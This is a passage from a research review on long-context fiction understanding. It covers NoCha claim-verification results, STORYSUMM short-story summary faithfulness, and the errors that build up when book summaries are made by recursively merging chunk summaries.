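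Karpinska and colleagues ran a statistical test that accounts for this repetition. The gap between sentence-level and whole-book pairs had a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. The gap between passage-level and whole-book pairs had a p-value of 0.96, so chance could easily produce the decline from 47.6% to 41.6%.

The study was too small to show whether the two kinds of pair were equally hard. Its estimates are compatible with odds of success on whole-book pairs from half to 1.7 times the odds on passage pairs. Reliably detecting a six-point gap with a single model would take roughly 1,100 pairs of each kind, more than NoCha contains altogether.

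The advantage of sentence-level pairs depends a good deal on one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which got 12 of its 13 sentence-level pairs right. Without it, pooled accuracy is 53.6% on sentence-level pairs, 47.3% on passage-level pairs and 41.4% on whole-book pairs, and the gap between sentence-level and whole-book pairs shrinks from 18 points to 12. GPT-4 Turbo did about as well on whole-book pairs (45.5%) as on sentence-level ones (46.2%), and much worse on passage-level ones (26.5%).

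So the evidence that these models found whole-book claims hardest is weak. Claims that a sentence or two could settle were probably easier than the rest, but there is no good reason to think the models found scattered evidence harder than a few consecutive paragraphs.

Sentence-level pairs weren't easy either. In a common test called "needle in a haystack", researchers plant an unrelated sentence in a long text and ask the model to find it. GPT-4 Turbo passed this test every time with texts of 128,000 tokens, but got only 6 of its 13 sentence-level pairs in NoCha right. A planted sentence stands out from the text around it, whereas the sentence needed to check a claim about a novel may use different words from the claim or make sense only to someone who knows the scene.

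Some of the difficulty comes from irrelevant text, which can make a claim harder for a model to judge even when the evidence is all in one part of the document. The researchers took 69 pairs about individual pieces in four collections, mostly of short stories, and gave the models either the relevant piece or the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus got 44 pairs right with the piece alone and 26 with the whole collection. The Gemini models were much less affected.

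Pooled accuracy also varied by type of book, from 56.4% for historical fiction to 38.8% for fantasy and other speculative fiction. That gap is about as wide as the one between sentence-level and whole-book pairs. Perhaps a model can use its training to fill in real-world details it missed, but has to learn an invented world's rules from the book. Only eight books have scope labels, so differences between types of book could easily distort a comparison by scope.

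### What retrieval found and missed

The gap is larger with retrieve-then-verify. Given 50 excerpts averaging 285 words each, about 17% of a typical book in total, GPT-4o judged 73.3% of the sentence-level pairs correctly but only 41.4% of the whole-book pairs. There are so few sentence-level pairs that each is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction is expected, since a single search is more likely to find one decisive sentence than every piece of scattered evidence.

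When GPT-4o was given five excerpts that did not contain the evidence, it mostly answered "false" rather than guessing. Its five-excerpt score on whole-book pairs, 25.9%, was almost exactly what guessing would give, but across all 1,001 pairs it rejected 90% of the false claims and accepted only 34% of the true ones. It rejected both claims in 619 pairs. GPT-4 Turbo also mostly answered "false" when Kim and colleagues gave it only the quotations that readers had chosen.

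Giving the model 50 excerpts instead of 5 raised accuracy on all three kinds of pair. GPT-4o with 50 excerpts scored 49.7% on the full set, slightly above Claude 3 Opus with entire books. Karpinska and colleagues suspect that retrieval does badly on whole-book pairs partly because the excerpts are in order of relevance rather than story order, which would make it hard to tell whether one event came before another.

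However, retrieval also did poorly when the evidence was in a single passage. With 50 excerpts instead of the entire book, GPT-4o scored 19 points lower on passage-level pairs but only about six points lower on whole-book pairs. The comparison is rough because the longest books did not fit into GPT-4o's input, so the entire-book scores exclude them. One possible reason for the larger drop is that a scene several paragraphs long can settle a claim while using few of the claim's words, and BM25 would then rank it low.

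### People who had read the book rarely went wrong

To check the labels, the researchers hired one new reader for each of six books and had them judge 152 claims in total. The new readers agreed with the original labels on 148 (97.4%). A fair comparison with the models counts pairs of claims. Karpinska and colleagues mention two disputed pairs, which would mean agreement on 74 of 76, but they also report 72 of 76. The readers therefore judged about 95% or 97% of the pairs correctly, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o.

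The researchers describe two disputes. In one, the new reader was wrong about whether a couple had been engaged for two years or three, a detail the book mentions once. In the other, the original writer had confused the novel *The Great Gatsby* with the film. Neither dispute was about combining scattered evidence. Two mistakes are too few to support a general rule, and the researchers did not break down the readers' accuracy by scope. Still, people who have read a whole book may be more likely to forget a small detail than to misjudge how the story fits together.

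The high agreement also reflects how the researchers chose the claims. The instructions required true claims to be indisputably true, and two of the researchers reviewed every pair and followed up any claim that seemed subjective. Agreement in NoCha, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.96. Kim and colleagues had no such filter, and their readers' agreement was 0.621 by kappa, a similar measure. If the new readers saw both claims of a pair together, that would also have given them an advantage over the models, which had to judge each claim on its own.

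NoCha's whole-book claims are therefore mostly clear-cut. One false claim about Benjamin Stevenson's mystery *Everyone on This Train Is a Suspect* is that none of the writers on the train joined an excursion, because they had to stay for a festival event. Claude 3 Opus accepted this after finding a passage in which chairs are set out for the festival audience. But Juliet, also an accomplished writer, did go, and the reader later learns that the festival had originally invited her too. To judge the claim, a checker has to know who counts as a writer and where each of them was that day. Readers who have gathered that information from several places in the book would have little to disagree about.

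A claim about what the same novel "is really about" would probably not have passed the review, though a few judgements of character did. A true claim about Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* calls a ghost named Clover benevolent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected it because the text never states that she is. A reader inferred it from Clover playing music to cheer the heroine up and trying to protect her from an evil spirit. The 97.4% figure may hold for claims like this one, but it is weak evidence of how well people would agree on a book's themes or overall message.

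### How a late disclosure settles the Emily Sparrow claim

The true claim about Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder* that Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected is that Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child and that she disappeared in 1966. It is a whole-document claim because a reader has to combine the following facts to identify the father.

1. In the chapters set in 1966, Emily is pregnant, and the father could be either John or Lord Gravesdown.
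2. Another family adopts the baby, Laura.
3. Laura grows up and has a daughter, Annie.
4. In the present-day story, Annie meets John, who confesses that he is her grandfather.

The confession alone isn't quite enough, because everyone has two grandfathers. The reader also needs to remember from the early chapters, which leave the question open, that Annie descends from Emily through Laura and that John was one of the two candidates.

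Gemini 1.5 Pro's explanation was that the text implies the father could be either John or Gravesdown. This is a fair account of the 1966 chapters, but not of the whole book.

A search would probably lead to the same error. Searching for "Emily", "pregnant" and "John" would lead to the 1966 chapters, but a conversation between Annie and her grandfather many years later might not mention Emily's pregnancy. A checker could avoid this by asking who Emily's child was and then searching for that person's descendants, but she would first have to suspect that the answer involved them.

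Gemini 1.5 Pro had the entire book, so the confession was in its input. It may have failed to connect the confession with Emily, or it may have required an explicit statement, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the benevolent ghost. Its explanation doesn't show which, so it's unclear whether the model needs help finding evidence or a different standard of proof.

### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

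Three of the researchers read the explanations that five models had given for correct verdicts on claims about books the researchers knew. The share of explanations with errors was 16.9% for Claude 3 Opus, 21.7% for GPT-4o, 28.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 45.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and 65.9% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. About a third of all 293 explanations contained errors.

Some errors did not affect the argument. Claude 3 Opus correctly accepted a claim about a conversation on a boat in John Brownlow's *Assassin Eighteen*, but named the wrong rescuers. Other errors left the verdict with no valid support. One false claim about *Inheritance* calls Owen Poole the cousin of a man named Trey, but Owen is the heroine's cousin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the family relationship and rejected the claim by wrongly stating that Owen isn't trying to solve the central mystery. It still got credit for a correct verdict.

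A model can particularly easily label a false claim correctly for the wrong reason, because any objection leads to the correct verdict. Scoring by pairs reduces this problem, since a model that invents objections will often reject the true claim too and fail the pair. A user who checks a summary doesn't have this safeguard, because she sees only one version of each claim.

A reader cannot rely on a model's quotations either. GPT-4o correctly rejected the claim that Stevenson's novel gives no hint of how the first victim dies until chapter 11, and it quoted a bloody handprint and a dripping weapon from the prologue as early hints. The quotations are real, but in that passage the narrator is describing what the prologues of mystery novels usually contain. The victim dies of poison, and the actual hint is a remark about having a drink with him. Across the test, about half of Claude 3 Opus's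 responses contained quotation marks, and the share was the same for right and wrong verdicts.

### Scores since 2024

All of these models are long out of date. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025), which is mainly about training small models for this task, reported that OpenAI's o1-preview led with 67.4%, nearly 12 points above GPT-4o's original score. The two figures may not come from exactly the same pairs, because Karpinska and colleagues kept adding books after the first study. When they collected the new claims, they put more emphasis on reasoning over long stretches of text.

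No higher score seems to have been published since, and there appear to be no NoCha results for the leading models of 2026. Researchers still use the test. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025), for example, used it to evaluate a new retrieval method. But the best evidence on newer models comes from other tests.

*SagaScale* (2026) asked models questions about full-length novels. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% correctly when given the entire book, 60.6% when it could direct its own searches and 50.1% with simple retrieval. Its accuracy stayed level as the books got longer, while most other models became less accurate. *LongBench Pro* (2026) also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance changed little with length on a broader mix of tasks in two languages, scoring 74.5 with texts of 8,000 tokens and 71.8 with texts of 256,000. *LongBench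 Pro* concluded that the best models can now handle the length itself, but still have difficulty with connecting distant parts of a text and with complex reasoning.

These scores aren't comparable with pair accuracy, and an overall average doesn't show how a model did on questions with scattered evidence. Still, the scores suggest that giving a model the entire book helps more than it used to. On the pairs that all the closed models judged in 2024, GPT-4o scored only about seven points higher with the entire book than with 50 excerpts. In *SagaScale*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over simple retrieval was more than four times as large, though the questions and retrieval systems differed.

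Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and the best current models very likely beat o1-preview on NoCha by a wide margin. They may have caught up with human readers on clear-cut claims like these. It is harder to predict whether they still do worse when the evidence is scattered, because higher overall scores could come from gains on any of the three kinds of pair.

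## STORYSUMM: errors in short-story summaries that careful readers miss

A claim about a novel can be hard to judge because the novel is long or because the evidence needs interpreting, and tests on whole books can't easily separate the two causes. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) uses 32 amateur short stories from the discussion site Reddit. The stories average 767 words and the summaries 139, so a checker has time to read every word, and length can hardly explain a missed error. *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, a later paper by Subbiah and colleagues, reuses the same stories.

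Three older models (Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude 2) summarized 11 of the stories, and three newer ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3) summarized the other 21, for a total of 96 summaries. Checkers had to decide whether each summary was faithful, ignoring commentary such as a remark that a story is about friendship in hard times, so the results cover events, motives and feelings but not a story's overall message.

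### Three searches for the same errors

The researchers compared three ways of having people check the summaries. In the first, three freelancers from Upwork judged each summary sentence by sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them objected to the same sentence. In the second, three of the researchers judged whole summaries. All three initially agreed on only 46% of them, and they discussed the rest until they settled on a label. In the third, GPT-4 listed possible errors and three other freelancers decided which ones were real.

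For the final labels, the researchers accepted every error that the first two groups had found. They reviewed the third group's errors and rejected the invalid ones. In one rejected case, the freelancers had accepted GPT-4's argument that a character was not the victim of a curse because it targeted her father, although she suffers under it too.

The final labels count 60 of the 96 summaries as unfaithful. The published percentages imply these results for each group:

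| Who checked | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Missed | Found by no other group | Faithful summaries wrongly flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 25 | 2 | None, by definition |
| Researchers, after discussion | 43 | 17 | 4 | None, by definition |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 10 | 6 | 15 |

The first two groups have no false alarms only because the final labels treat all their objections as correct. The numbers missed are minimums, since the labels can't include an error that all three groups overlooked. The sentence-by-sentence freelancers caught 24 of the 43 summaries that the researchers found unfaithful, or 56%. As a rough estimate, if they caught the same share of all unfaithful summaries, there would be about 63 in total, and the three searches would have found nearly all of them. But readers probably tend to miss the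 same details, so the true total may well be higher.

### When everyone agrees and an error remains

The freelancers who judged summaries sentence by sentence agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85, but still missed 25 unfaithful summaries. Readers who all overlook the same mistake count as agreeing, so the readers in Kim and colleagues' study of books could also have missed errors despite their agreement.

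In one summary, a woman tries to charm a gay man, who turns her down and insults her. In the story, the insult comes from his husband. Only the freelancers who had GPT-4's suggestions caught this, though the mistake is obvious once someone points it out. Subbiah and colleagues observed that easily detected errors tended to concern the main events, while hard ones often involved small details or slight twists of meaning, such as a wrong pronoun. Many of the missed errors were therefore in claims that readers could check against a line or two of the story. Even when the source is short, readers miss errors through inattention as well as difficulties of interpretation.

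Checking one sentence at a time doesn't fully prevent such lapses. Zhang and colleagues found that people also seem to accept a sentence when most of its parts are right. A manual review confirmed that some sentences labeled "faithful" contained unsupported parts.

Specific suggestions from a model can help people find errors they would otherwise miss. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), the researchers checked possible errors that a model had flagged in an existing dataset. They found real errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that the dataset labelled consistent.

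The kind of help seems to matter, though. Subbiah and colleagues tested several kinds on the 33 summaries by older models, 25 of which were unfaithful. Freelancers without help found 12 of the 25 and accepted all eight faithful summaries. Those who first read a critique by Claude found only nine and rejected three faithful summaries. Those given GPT-4's list of possible errors found 21 and rejected one faithful summary. These numbers are small. A published example suggests why the critiques failed. Claude correctly pointed out that the summary has a character agree to go to rehab too early, but then called the inconsistency minor and the summary consistent overall.

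The choice of checkers mattered even more. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled 97% of the summaries faithful, while Upwork freelancers doing the same task labelled 64% faithful. Both percentages appear to come from the same 33 summaries, only 24% of which are faithful according to the final labels.

Errors may also be getting harder to notice as models improve. The freelancers who checked sentence by sentence found 15 unfaithful summaries by older models and 20 by newer ones. All three freelancers objected to the same sentence in nine of the 15, but in only five of the 20. The two sets of models summarized different stories, however, which could explain some of the change.

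### A wrong motive and a wrong feeling

One story is narrated by a man expecting a woman on Valentine's Day. ChatGPT's summary states that he prepares a meal for her, then stabs her and carves out her heart to eat. The murder is right, but the reason for the cooking is wrong. To see this, a reader has to combine several details:

1. Half an hour before she is due, he hurries to cook and decides on pasta with white sauce.
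2. He sets out only one plate, which puzzles her.
3. She reacts just as every earlier valentine has.
4. He places her heart on the plate and feasts, as he does every year.

He was cooking for himself all along, and her heart was one of the ingredients. The first detail seems to confirm the summary's claim, and a reader who accepts it may not reconsider it after the murder. The researchers found this error, but neither group of freelancers did, even though the whole story fits on a page.

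Another error concerns how a narrator feels when visiting a mother's grave. The narrator remembers her as sweet and witty, then hears her voice. All three older models described the encounter as pleasant, and two wrote that the narrator found comfort in it. But the voice calls the narrator a brat and complains about past ingratitude. The narrator replies that she is telling "a different story" and that at least she won't hurt the narrator or Hector anymore. This last remark shows that the mother was cruel, which changes how a reader should take the fond memories. Any comfort seems to come from knowing that she can no longer do harm. A checker who looked up only the memories would accept all three summaries.

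### Authors judge summaries of their own stories

In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked writers to judge summaries of their own stories, because an outside reader may misunderstand a story just as a model does. Nine writers, most of whom had a writing degree and earlier publications, supplied 25 stories of up to about 9,900 tokens. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 summarized them, though Claude refused two. Because the stories were unpublished, the models could not have seen them, or any discussion of them, in training.

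The writers gave the top mark for faithfulness, meaning everything was correct, to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. The second-highest mark was for summaries that were mostly accurate but unclear on some details, so not all of the other summaries contained clear errors.

Seven of the writers then highlighted individual errors, and they marked an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in summaries they had just rated entirely correct. A few bad summaries could account for much of that average, but it still suggests that even a story's writer can overlook errors when judging a summary as a whole.

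GPT-4 and Claude, the two better models, did about as well on the longer stories as on the shorter ones, so length does not seem to have been their main problem, at least up to 10,000 tokens. Llama, which had to summarize longer stories in chunks, seemed to get worse with length, but the trend was not statistically significant.

STORYSUMM records 104 faithfulness errors, including 39 about what a character did, 23 about feelings and 15 about causes. Feelings and causes accounted for 24 of the 42 errors by GPT-4 and Claude, but only 14 of Llama's 62. The better models apparently got more of the basic events right, so a larger share of their errors concerned why things happened and how characters felt. As in Kim and colleagues' study, these counts are not error rates.

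Many of these errors involved subtext, meaning what a story implies without stating it. In one story, a narrator on a summit says that the cold "settled into me", which the writer meant as a sign of death. One summary said instead that the narrator decides to stay there. In another story, the narrator claims to want a small, normal life and describes a woman as just like him, then adds that she loves traveling. GPT-4 wrote that the two share a desire for a simple life, apparently based on the narrator's claims, although the detail about traveling is a reason to doubt them. All three models scored lower on stories with unreliable narrators, but the gaps were small and only ten stories had one.

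Newer models may be able to recognize more subtext than their summaries show. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) gave six models fictional stories that allude to historical events. All six were much more accurate when the prompt asked for a historical interpretation, which an ordinary request for a summary doesn't do. However, the stories were machine-written and not very subtle.

### How models did as judges

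*STORYSUMM* compares automatic checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of unfaithful summaries that a checker rejects and the percentage of faithful ones that it accepts. A checker that gives every summary the same verdict scores 50%.

No automatic method in this 2024 test scored above 70% against the final labels. GPT-4 scored 57.8% when it judged each summary as a whole, and 52.8% when it had to give its reasoning first. The best score on all 96 summaries was 65.3%, from Kim and colleagues' method, in which GPT-4 judges one claim at a time. A smaller trained model, UniEval, scored 69.2% on the 33 summaries the researchers used to tune it, but 54.3% on the other 63.

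The claim-by-claim method and the sentence-by-sentence freelancers each flagged 35 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. The freelancers scored higher, 79.2% against 65.3%, only because the method raised ten false alarms and the freelancers, by definition, could not raise any. Of the 40 unfaithful summaries that at least one group of people had missed, the method flagged 21 and the freelancers 15, so the method must have flagged at least six that the freelancers overlooked, though perhaps not always for the right reason. It also missed six of the 20 that all three groups of people had caught, so it would work better alongside a human reader than in place of one.

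The method was less useful on the writers' stories. It rated about 99% of claims faithful for each of the three models, although the writers had found Llama far less faithful than the others. When Claude judged whole summaries, it gave 85% of them the top faithfulness mark, while the writers gave that mark to 27%. Claude's marks had almost no correlation with the writers' marks (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). GPT-4's correlation was 0.37.

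There is little evidence on how newer models do with these stories. In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite any sentence that had a problem. When they counted each rewritten sentence as flagged, the model's balanced accuracy on the faithfulness labels was about 68%. They tested single sentences, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores. There seem to be no results for the leading models of 2026.

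*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reported a balanced accuracy of 82.5% for GPT-5 on other texts. GPT-5 found 71% of the unfaithful sentences, and about 70% of its flags were correct. The score excludes unclear cases, and the sources were passages such as news reports, which usually state facts openly. GPT-5 would probably beat the 2024 methods on the short stories too, but perhaps by less than these figures suggest.

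### Errors and differences of reading

Some of these errors may be places where reasonable people read a story differently. Two researchers relabelled the sentences for *Is the Top Still Spinning?* and classed most of the unfaithful ones as subjective. The causes included loose wording, explicit interpretation, minor details that a summary assumes, and causal steps that it skips. In one summary, a beam of light takes a man from his car. The story mentions a gas station drink and the light, but never puts him in a car. Many readers would make the same assumption, so 60 unfaithful summaries out of 96 is a strict count.

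But a disputed sentence may still be flawed. In the same study, three people judged sentences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had chosen to rewrite. At least two of them considered 89% of the rewrites faithful, compared with 20% of the originals. If a small change in wording satisfies most readers, the problem was probably in the summary rather than the story.

*STORYSUMM* tried to limit the problem by excluding commentary, dropping stories on which agreement could not be reached and discussing each disputed label. Some of its decisions are still debatable. In one story, a girl keeps telling a stray terrier "I'll see you tomorrow", and the dog concludes that Tomorrow is his name. *STORYSUMM* marked a summary as unfaithful for calling him "a small terrier named Tomorrow". A reader can infer that the dog is mistaken, but the story is told from his point of view, and a summary could reasonably keep to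 it.

In *Reading Subtext*, each writer made the final judgment on summaries of their own work, and unsupported interpretation was a separate category from faithfulness. Relying on the writer avoids disputes between readers, but writers know what they intended and may not notice when it isn't in the text. One writer objected that a summary described an ending as contented when it was supposed to be contemplative. If the text doesn't make that clear, the summary may be faithful to the story as written. No second reader judged these summaries, so we can't tell how often this happened.

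Ding and colleagues instead gave unclear cases their own labels. Of 2,044 summary sentences, about 15% were unfaithful, 9% depended on outside knowledge and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. A summary depends on outside knowledge if, for example, it says a golfer won the Masters when the source mentions only a green jacket, the prize for winning it. Since so few of these sentences were ambiguous, telling errors from interpretations is probably a much bigger problem for fiction than for news.

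Careful readers missed clear errors in the short-story summaries, and a more lenient standard would not explain why, although it would lower the number of errors. One summary says the man insults the woman, but in the story his husband does. No reasonable reading supports the summary's claim, yet two of the three groups missed the error.

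## Book summaries built from summaries of parts, and where their errors lie

The stories in *STORYSUMM* were short enough for a model to read in one pass. Until recently most books were too long for that, so researchers had models summarize a book in parts and then summarize the summaries. Any statement about the whole book in the final summary is therefore based only on earlier summaries, not on the full text.

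Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize books from summaries of their parts. They chose books as a test of what they call scalable oversight, the general problem of how people can train a model on a task whose results take too long to judge. Their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. A simple program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, roughly 200 for an average book, and the model summarized each one. The program then joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13 for the model to summarize again, so the model worked from the book's own words only in the first round. It also received summaries of what came before, as far as they fit. This continued until one summary remained, usually after four rounds, and most rounds shortened the text by a factor of five to ten.

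### Judging each step without reading the book

Paid workers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared the model's summaries and picked the better ones. Wu and colleagues told them to judge a summary only against the text the model had worked from in that round. That text was a page or two of the book in the first round and a few pages of summaries in later rounds.

Reading a first-round passage took about two and a half minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took another minute and a half. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours, and summarizing it took over an hour more. People who had never read the book could do the short tasks well because they didn't have to judge whether a summary was true of the book.

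To evaluate the final summaries, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads and had two people read each one, write a summary, and rate the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and just over 15% got a 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human-written ones.

The final summaries also scored well below the summaries from any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from round to round. That probably explains most of the gap, though a rater who knows the book may also be stricter than one who has seen three pages of it. The ratings covered omissions and coherence as well as accuracy, so the gap doesn't measure unfaithful claims alone.

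One of the model's published summaries of Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* shows what readers objected to. In the novel, a girl named Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In the summary, the crash kills her best friend, Mo, who later appears at a wedding. The summary also makes Oz the brother of Vance, who is the boyfriend of Oz's sister in the novel. Readers gave it 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy.

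In a model's summary of Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, the heroine's brother Buzz dies of a heroin overdose soon after the family reaches America, and someone called Nana dies the same way years later. A reader's summary includes only one brother, Nana. The model seems to have turned a nickname into a second person. A summary of any passage that uses just one of the names could be faithful to that passage, and only a checker who knows that both names belong to the same man would see the mistake.

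### Errors that pass every step

In a scene from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but Wu and colleagues' model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. In the next round, a worker sees this summary and not the chapter, so she will accept a merged summary that includes a proposal. She would also have reason to mark down one that correctly mentioned a dance, since the text she judges by doesn't mention it. Judging each step separately can therefore train a model to pass an error on.

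Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let workers consult the book when the summaries they were given looked contradictory or confusing. They decided against it because their models could take in so little text and because it would have made the work harder. Access to the book would have helped with the two brothers, since a worker might have wondered who Buzz was. It would have helped less with the marriage proposal, which is plausible enough in a Jane Austen novel that a worker might not have checked it.

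A merged summary can also go wrong when no step contains an error. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details, spread over many chapters, that together suggest growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, yet the feeling may be one of the book's main themes. Clues in a mystery are similar, since their importance only becomes clear later. A worker who judges a single step would find no fault with it, because a good summary leaves out minor details.

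The tree of summaries does make some claims easier to check. A reader can trace an isolated fact in the final summary through the earlier summaries to a passage in the book, much as Metropolitansky and Larson's tracing method does. But if the chunk summaries left out a theme, the reader can't trace it to the relevant passages this way, and if the model invented the theme while merging, there is nothing to trace.

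### How faithful parts can produce an unfaithful whole

Hierarchical merging now needs only prompts and no special training. Suppose a model uses it to summarize a four-part novel about a doctor named Ruth.

| Part | Chunk summary | A detail the summary leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth gives up her hospital job in the city and moves in with her sick father. | She asks his solicitor whether the will still names her brother. |
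| 2 | Ruth nurses her father and quarrels with her brother, Tom, who wants him in a care home. | She has worked out how much of the house's value the fees would use up. |
| 3 | The father dies and leaves Ruth the house. Tom stops speaking to her. | An estate agent had valued the house the week before. |
| 4 | Ruth sells the house and goes back to the city. | She leaves without visiting the grave. |

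All four chunk summaries are faithful. The model then merges them in pairs:

1. Parts 1 and 2 become "Ruth gives up her job to nurse her father at home, against her brother's wishes."
2. Parts 3 and 4 become "After the father's death, Ruth inherits his house, loses touch with her brother, sells up and returns to the city."
3. The final merge gives "Ruth's devotion to her father costs her her brother."

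The first merge introduces the mistake with the word "to", which implies that Ruth left her job in order to nurse her father. The chunk summaries report both events but not that one was the reason for the other, and the novel suggests that she came for the house. Anyone who had only the chunk summaries would make the same assumption, and the final merge turns it into a statement about her character.

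A spot-check would not help much. Someone who looks up the scenes between Ruth and her father will find her cooking his meals and counting out his pills, which seems to confirm the claim. To reject it, the checker would have to notice four small details far apart in the novel and see that they fit together. A model that reads the whole novel at once has those details in its input, but it may still fail to connect them, as Gemini 1.5 Pro apparently did with Emily Sparrow's child.

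Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals*, from the study by Kim and colleagues, attributes Iris's ambition to a wish to learn the truth about the war that killed her mother and her brother Forest. It describes him as her late brother, but near the end Iris is still searching for him. In the novel's early chapters, Iris hasn't heard from Forest for months, and he later turns out to be alive. The model probably changed Forest from missing to dead at some step and then based Iris's motive on his death, but the final summary doesn't show which step introduced the error.

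### Chronology, endings and back matter

Kim and colleagues had their models merge neighbouring summaries in pairs. They used chunks of 2,048 tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Mixtral, so an average book gave about 60 chunks and needed six rounds of merging. The chunks were 100,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo and 180,000 for Claude 3 Opus, so these two models often received the entire book in one prompt. The study therefore roughly compares a lot of merging with very little, although the models also differ in other ways.

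If each round of summarizing and merging made 3% of the still-correct claims wrong, seven rounds would make 19% of the claims wrong and two rounds only 6%. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, the two most similar models, show no such gap. Readers labelled 78% of the claims faithful for both. Merging may damage individual claims less than expected, or GPT-4 Turbo may have made new mistakes because it had to handle so much text at once.

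Readers complained less often about chronology in summaries from the two models that used long chunks. They did so for a third of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and 36% of GPT-4 Turbo's. For the three models that used short chunks, the figures were 46% for GPT-4, 50% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 62% for Mixtral. The gap between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 is only about three summaries, but the pattern makes sense. A chunk summary may describe a flashback without marking it as one, and the model that merges it then can't put it in its proper place. Wu and colleagues' readers had also noticed trouble with flashbacks, and with novels such as *Transcendent Kingdom* that aren't told in chronological order.

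Long chunks also seemed to lead models to overemphasize the end of the book. Readers felt that at least 20% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries did this, compared with 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's. One reader complained that a summary gave disproportionate attention to the epilogue. These percentages represent only about five summaries for Claude 3 Opus and two for GPT-4 Turbo, so they are thin evidence of a general weakness. In 2021, readers reported the opposite problem with Wu and colleagues' models, saying that they concentrated on earlier material.

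A summary that gives too much weight to the ending can mislead a reader about the book as a whole, even if every claim in it is faithful. If two sisters feud for 300 pages and make up in the epilogue, a summary that spends half its length on the epilogue makes the novel look like a story of reconciliation.

Some errors came from pages outside the story, such as acknowledgements and author biographies, which Kim and colleagues left in the files. The last chunk of some books contained little else. This material affected five of the 26 summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo, five by GPT-4, six by GPT-4 Turbo and nine by Mixtral. Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* ends with the author thanking her agents and editors. GPT-4's summary of *You, Again* discusses a cruise ship subplot that the author had cut from the novel. The model apparently took it from an interview printed at the back.

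GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Six Scorched Roses* is another example. Besides adding social-media users to the novel, it gives the book themes including the contrast between real and online selves, loneliness in a digital age and the dangers of viral fame. It concludes that the book spans the mystical and the digital. The reader replied that the story covers none of this and isn't set in the modern world.

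The summary introduces the social-media users as a parallel to the heroine's journey. A model might well write this when merging two unrelated summaries, one of the novel and one based on a list of the author's accounts. If that happened here, the claim that the book connects the two worlds came from the merge and was in neither summary. Claude 3 Opus refused to merge a similar pair of summaries for another novel, which was more useful than inventing a theme.

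These errors should be easy to prevent. Wu and colleagues removed most such pages with simple rules and told workers to leave the summary blank for any that remained. Removing the pages at the back later seemed unnecessary to them, perhaps because the model had learned from the blank summaries.

### Putting source text back into the merge

Each time a model merges summaries, it may add something untrue, and it has no source text to check against. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, added source text to the merging step. They had two Llama 3.1 models summarize 194 recent books and 151 sets of US court documents, all over 100,000 tokens long, in chunks of 8,000 tokens. In every round they also selected sentences or short passages from the source. Depending on the version, the model either merged the summaries using these passages as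 evidence or merged the passages instead of the summaries.

Their main comparison with expert-written summaries used a score called PRISMA, which breaks both summaries into single facts and measures how well the two sets match, so it penalizes omissions as well as errors. For books, the larger model scored 42.2 with plain merging and 45.6 when it also had key sentences from the source. When the key sentences replaced the summaries, the score fell to 23.5. Summaries made from key sentences alone tended to dwell on casual dialogue and scene descriptions, while the chunk summaries, despite their faults, preserved the outline of the story.

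Ou and Lapata also checked by hand the claims in summaries of one novel, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*. They found 72.7% of the claims correct when merging used key sentences as evidence and 59.1% with plain merging. These percentages fit 16 and 13 correct claims out of 22, and a difference of three claims is encouraging but far from conclusive.

AlignScore, another of their scores, measures how well a summary agrees with chunks of the source. For the books, the larger model got its highest AlignScore (78.4) in a version where passages replaced the summaries. That version also had the lowest PRISMA score (21.8). An automatic check that matches a summary to the source piece by piece can evidently give a high score to a summary that sticks to small details and misses the story.

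Extra passages would probably not have fixed the summary of Ruth's story. Ou and Lapata's methods select the most important sentences in a chunk, or passages that resemble its summary. In the second part of the novel, they would select the nursing scenes and the quarrel with Tom, not a remark about care-home fees.

### Merging compared with reading the whole book

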